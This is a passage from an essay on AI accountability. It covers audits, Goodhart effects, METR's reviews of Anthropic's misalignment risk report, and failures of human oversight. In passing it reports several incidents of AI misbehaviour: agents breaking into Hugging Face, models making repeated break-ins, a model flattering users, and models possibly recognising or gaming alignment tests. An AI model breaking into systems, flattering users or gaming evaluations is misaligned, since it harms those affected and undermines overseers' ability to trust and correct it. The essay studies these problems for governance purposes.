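Inspectors can have a similar problem. The accounting professor Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's own controls because examining the work itself is harder and more expensive. The organisation then has a reason to become good at producing whatever the auditors inspect. Guidehouse, for example, checked Meta's calculations using totals that Meta had supplied.

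AI developers can game a test without intending to. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish their models' scores on tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), but that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

Outside tests found that Meta's system did make the audiences for ads more racially balanced. Even so, Goodhart's point that a target can change the thing it is supposed to measure is a good reason to distrust a single figure that an organisation both produces and benefits from. The bank could guard against this by having someone outside the lending department read a random sample of refusals, since inviting wealthy pensioners to apply would not improve those files.

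### Who chooses the standard

Monitoring can't establish whether its threshold is right, or whether the organisation should be measuring that quantity at all. If accountability includes justifying the standard, even monitoring that nobody can game satisfies only part of the duty. Amsterdam officials could calculate the false positive share to a decimal place, but they still had to explain why they had chosen it over the false positive rate.

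European law may leave this choice to the person overseeing the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) considers an employer using a hiring tool with a statistical measure of fairness built in by its provider. The AI Act requires human oversight that protects candidates' fundamental rights. On the paper's reading, the employer's overseer would therefore have to consider EU non-discrimination law instead of deferring to the provider's measure. Judges applying that law have relied more on context and intuition than on statistics, so the tool could consistently meet its fairness target while the employer broke the law.

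There may be no accepted standard to apply to the most serious risks. Cotra, who helped investigate OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, thinks much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and the companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

A defender of monitoring can reply that measurements help people see that a standard is wrong. Amsterdam's figures on its own caseworkers forced officials to take seriously an old complaint that the caseworkers were biased. But this benefit depends on somebody being willing to reconsider the standard, and an organisation that sets its own threshold and hears about it only from its own staff may never do so.

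### METR's review of Anthropic

A company that monitors itself answers to no outside forum. Even if its monitoring team is good, its managers decide what to do with the findings and may have reasons to ignore them. The obvious remedy is to let outsiders examine the evidence, as Anthropic has done with METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate OpenAI.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that the company's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. Anthropic argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit several kinds of harm. It also lists weaknesses in its case, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*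 (2026), a commentary on the report, the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact anything, but it made no redactions. After hearing Anthropic's comments, the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

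Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

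If the models are safe mostly because they can't yet do much harm, the reassurance will weaken as they become more capable, unless the monitoring improves too. The review also shows why access matters, since someone who had read only the public version would have rated the monitoring more highly.

Anthropic has responded to such criticism by offering more access. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). According to the article's headline, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

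The October review predates these terms, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on extensive private data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

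In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. He argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, whose employees share its office building. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has, he argues, whereas a bank has no such power over its supervisors.

METR's reviews have had some effect, though. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected at the time that Anthropic would revise the public version. Collecting records for METR also led Anthropic to discover the fourth break-in by its models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a wider search of roughly 481 million records then found no further cases as serious.

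METR can question Anthropic, judge it and embarrass it. Many ombudsmen can do little more, and Bovens counted them as accountability forums. But an ombudsman's office exists by law, whereas METR's access depends on the company it examines, as Gyges rightly points out. The arrangement will be tested when METR reaches a conclusion that would cost Anthropic a lot of money.

### Disclosure without power

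Publishing a monitor's findings means that anyone could act as a forum, the body that holds an organisation to account. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford explained in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) why this may achieve little. Disclosure changes an organisation's behaviour only if someone who sees the information can use it to make the organisation change. The people with the most reason to look often have the least power to do this. If nothing happens after they look, disclosure may make them more cynical, and the organisation can still take credit for being open.

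New York's hiring law is close to a pure example of disclosure without consequences, because an employer can publish a terrible impact ratio and keep using the tool. But the law is also some evidence against Ananny and Crawford, because the published information became useful when it reached a public body with the power to investigate. Researchers' lists of the audits gave the city, and then the Comptroller, companies to review, and no rejected applicant could have supplied those lists alone.

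Influential outsiders can also fail to change a company. Percy and d'Avila Garcez describe senior advisory boards at AI companies that couldn't bring about change from within and turned to public criticism, which alienated the staff they had hoped to influence. Accountability therefore requires somebody who is obliged to respond to the audience, however well informed or well known that audience is.

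### Repair without remedy

Repairing a system doesn't fulfil an organisation's obligations to the people it has already wronged, so a company could monitor its systems perfectly and still meet none of those obligations.

The consequences in Bovens's definition of accountability need not include compensation. Under that definition, a bank that pays a large fine has been held to account even if its customers get nothing. But the OECD's guidance and several other sets of principles also call for remediation, so an organisation that has signed up to them can't cite Bovens's definition to avoid it.

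Engineers can extend the monitoring loop to past cases. The bank refused 2,050 of its 5,000 applicants in the week when its income data were wrong. Its staff could rerun those applications with the correct incomes, identify everyone the model would now approve, and write to them with a new offer. This might take a few days. A new offer would not help an applicant who had lost a flat because the loan didn't arrive, so the bank should also ask about losses, and someone there would need the authority to pay for them.

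Rerunning past cases works only if there is a right answer to calculate. OpenAI, for example, couldn't have calculated what its users would have done if its model's responses hadn't been flattering for four days. In such cases, the organisation has to invite people to come forward and judge their claims individually, which no monitor can do.

### The person in the loop

Many laws and company policies deal with these problems by putting a person in charge of the system. That person is supposed to notice when the system is wrong, apply the right standard and correct the individual case.

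*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies, compares them with research on what people can do, and concludes that people often can't perform the oversight the policies describe. People tend to defer to a computer's advice even when it is wrong (automation bias), and when they do override it, they often choose the wrong cases. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for it.

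Later experiments mostly support him. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people chose among equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations, some with advice from a simulated AI. HR Dive reports that people working alone, or with a neutral AI, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, while those with a biased AI largely adopted its bias. Participants could choose fairly on their own, so the biased advice appears to have changed their decisions.

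Experts can also fail to notice that a system has broken. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers cut in steps from 90 per cent to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to 58 per cent. Only six mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked. The common suggestion of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. In the last stage, the physicians who did this were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the others.

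This was a laboratory task, and over a third of the physicians were still in training. The failure was also much more abrupt than most real ones, but this makes the result more worrying, because a sudden collapse ought to be easier to notice than a slow decline.

A second AI may not solve the problem either. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related tasks. With AI assistance, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that people in that study were right 62.5 per cent of the time when working alone, and 61.7 or 64.5 per cent of the time with help, depending on which of two assistants they used. But where the AI was wrong, the share of errors people caught fell from 36.7 to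 20.6 per cent. If those rates applied to 100 wrongly refused loans, reviewers would catch about 37 of the errors without assistance and 21 with it. Monitoring only the reviewers' overall accuracy would show almost no change.

Oversight can improve under better conditions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that fairness explanations made simulated parole decisions fairer, though the researchers also simulated the AI and its explanations. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave people work by AI agents that contained hidden defects, such as faulty logic for refunds. Participants fixed 27.8 per cent of the defects in the first round and 51.4 per cent in the second. Most people who ran a check that could expose the defect recognised it, so the larger problem was getting people to run the right check.

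Choosing reviewers who are good at the task may also help. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports that people differ widely in their ability to tell faces apart, so some reviewers will be much better than others at checking facial-recognition matches.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what overseers need, including training on cases where the system is known to be wrong, the freedom to override it without damaging their careers, and information about its limits when they make a decision. An employer could test whether it had met these conditions by inserting known mistakes into the overseers' normal work and counting how many they caught. Few organisations seem to publish this figure, though it would be better evidence than a policy of keeping a human in the loop.

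Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the conditions for oversight may be getting worse. They argue that long use of AI erodes the skills overseers need, and that companies leave nearly all the checking to users without giving them the means to do it.

### Blame for the nearest operator

Giving the nearest human operator responsibility for an automated system without the means to exercise it can also leave that person with the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447. In both, public blame fell heavily on the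 operators, although the design of the automation and its controls had made their task much harder.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez describe a case that could arise, in which a company runs many therapy chatbots at once and employs one therapist to take over whenever a chatbot writes a phrase listed as dangerous. The therapist has no influence over the chatbots or the list, and may have only seconds to understand a conversation, but is responsible if a patient is harmed.

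Some responsibility should still rest with people on the front line. Patients reasonably expect a therapist to act on a clear warning, and a company with no named overseer is even harder to hold to account. But people should be responsible for what they have the power to decide. If the therapist misses a warning because the company assigned her 40 conversations at once, the manager who chose that number should answer for it.

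Under Green's proposal, a public agency would have to justify its decision to use an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. This would be slow, and a legislature might approve a bad system anyway, but the agency could no longer just assume that human oversight works.

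Even a perfect overseer would still belong to the organisation. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the judge, doctor or recruiter who uses the system, and should also cover whether the person being judged can understand, question and influence the decision. The woman with the joint account needed someone at the bank who could listen to her, because a reviewer who saw only her file would have reached the same decision as the model.

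### When nobody seems responsible

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem from that of many hands. He began with the common view that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know what it will do and control it. But a machine that learns from experience may act in ways that neither its makers nor its operators could have predicted. If such a machine causes harm, nobody had enough control over it to deserve the blame. Matthias thought society would have to stop using such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

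Sometimes nobody seems responsible for what an AI system did until one looks at earlier decisions. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards. A person can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out. The law can also require a company to pay for damage without finding anyone at fault, which compensates the victim but doesn't establish who, if anyone, behaved badly.

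In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to prevent the gap from arising. Writing mainly about autonomous weapons, they adapted an idea from the philosophy of free will, that people control their actions if those actions respond to reasons. Their account sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires the system's actions to always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and accepts that they may be responsible for its effects.

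The refused loan fails both the tracking and tracing conditions. Even if the bank's managers believe that a customer shouldn't suffer for someone else's conduct, their model can't respond to that reason, because its data don't show who caused the missed payments. Tracing fails because the manager who chose the cut-off has left, and a log naming him helps only if somebody still at the bank understands the decision and will answer for it.

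On this account, a person may approve every output and still have no meaningful control. A system that runs unattended may be under control if its designers built it well. This account fits the experiments on oversight better than the usual demand for a human in the loop does. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* similarly argues that adding a supervisor guarantees very little when a system works at a speed and scale far beyond human ability.

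European rules now contain something close to the tracing condition. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers who follow the code must decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each serious risk. They must also give those people enough staff, money, computing power and information. Without these resources, people could be blamed for risks they had no means to manage.

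Tracking is harder to put into practice, because reasons conflict. A bank's shareholders, regulator and applicants may all have legitimate reasons for wanting different cut-offs, and the tracking condition includes no rule for choosing between them. Engineers have tried to make the theory measurable for self-driving cars, but *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* accepts that ideas such as responsibility will always be partly qualitative. A company could measure how often drivers take back the wheel in time, but it would still need an argument about whether it was fair to expect this of them.

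### Principles without a profession

By 2019, dozens of companies and governments had published AI principles that closely resembled those of medical ethics. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*, published that year, the Oxford philosopher Brent Mittelstadt doubted that such principles would be enough. He argued that principles work in medicine because of supporting conditions that AI development largely lacks. AI developers have no common aim comparable to the patient's health and no formal duty to put the people affected first. They lack a long professional history that has established what good conduct looks like. They also have few proven methods for turning principles into practice and face few legal or professional penalties for ignoring them.

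Monitoring mainly addresses the lack of methods. Even with an excellent fairness monitor, an engineer still works for the lender, not the applicant, and can't lose a licence for ignoring an alarm. The bankers and recruiters who put their company's interests ahead of fairness behaved much as Mittelstadt would have expected.

Elizabeth Seger's reply, *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), agrees that engineers can't simply derive design rules from high-level principles, but argues that the principles' main value is in shaping the culture of the people who build AI. Medicine didn't begin with a complete set of professional norms either. On this view, it is too early to dismiss the principles for not having produced the institutions that Mittelstadt found missing.

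Published principles also give critics a standard to cite. When OpenAI's model began to flatter people, outsiders could point out that the company was breaking its own written rule, which is a more effective complaint than disliking the model's tone. But a company can rewrite its own rules at any time, so published principles help critics most when they are also in a law or a contract.

Since Mittelstadt wrote in 2019, the EU's AI Act has introduced new penalties, and American plaintiffs have asked courts to decide what AI companies owe the people their products harm. These developments weaken his fourth point but support his conclusion, because they add the kind of enforcement he thought principles needed.
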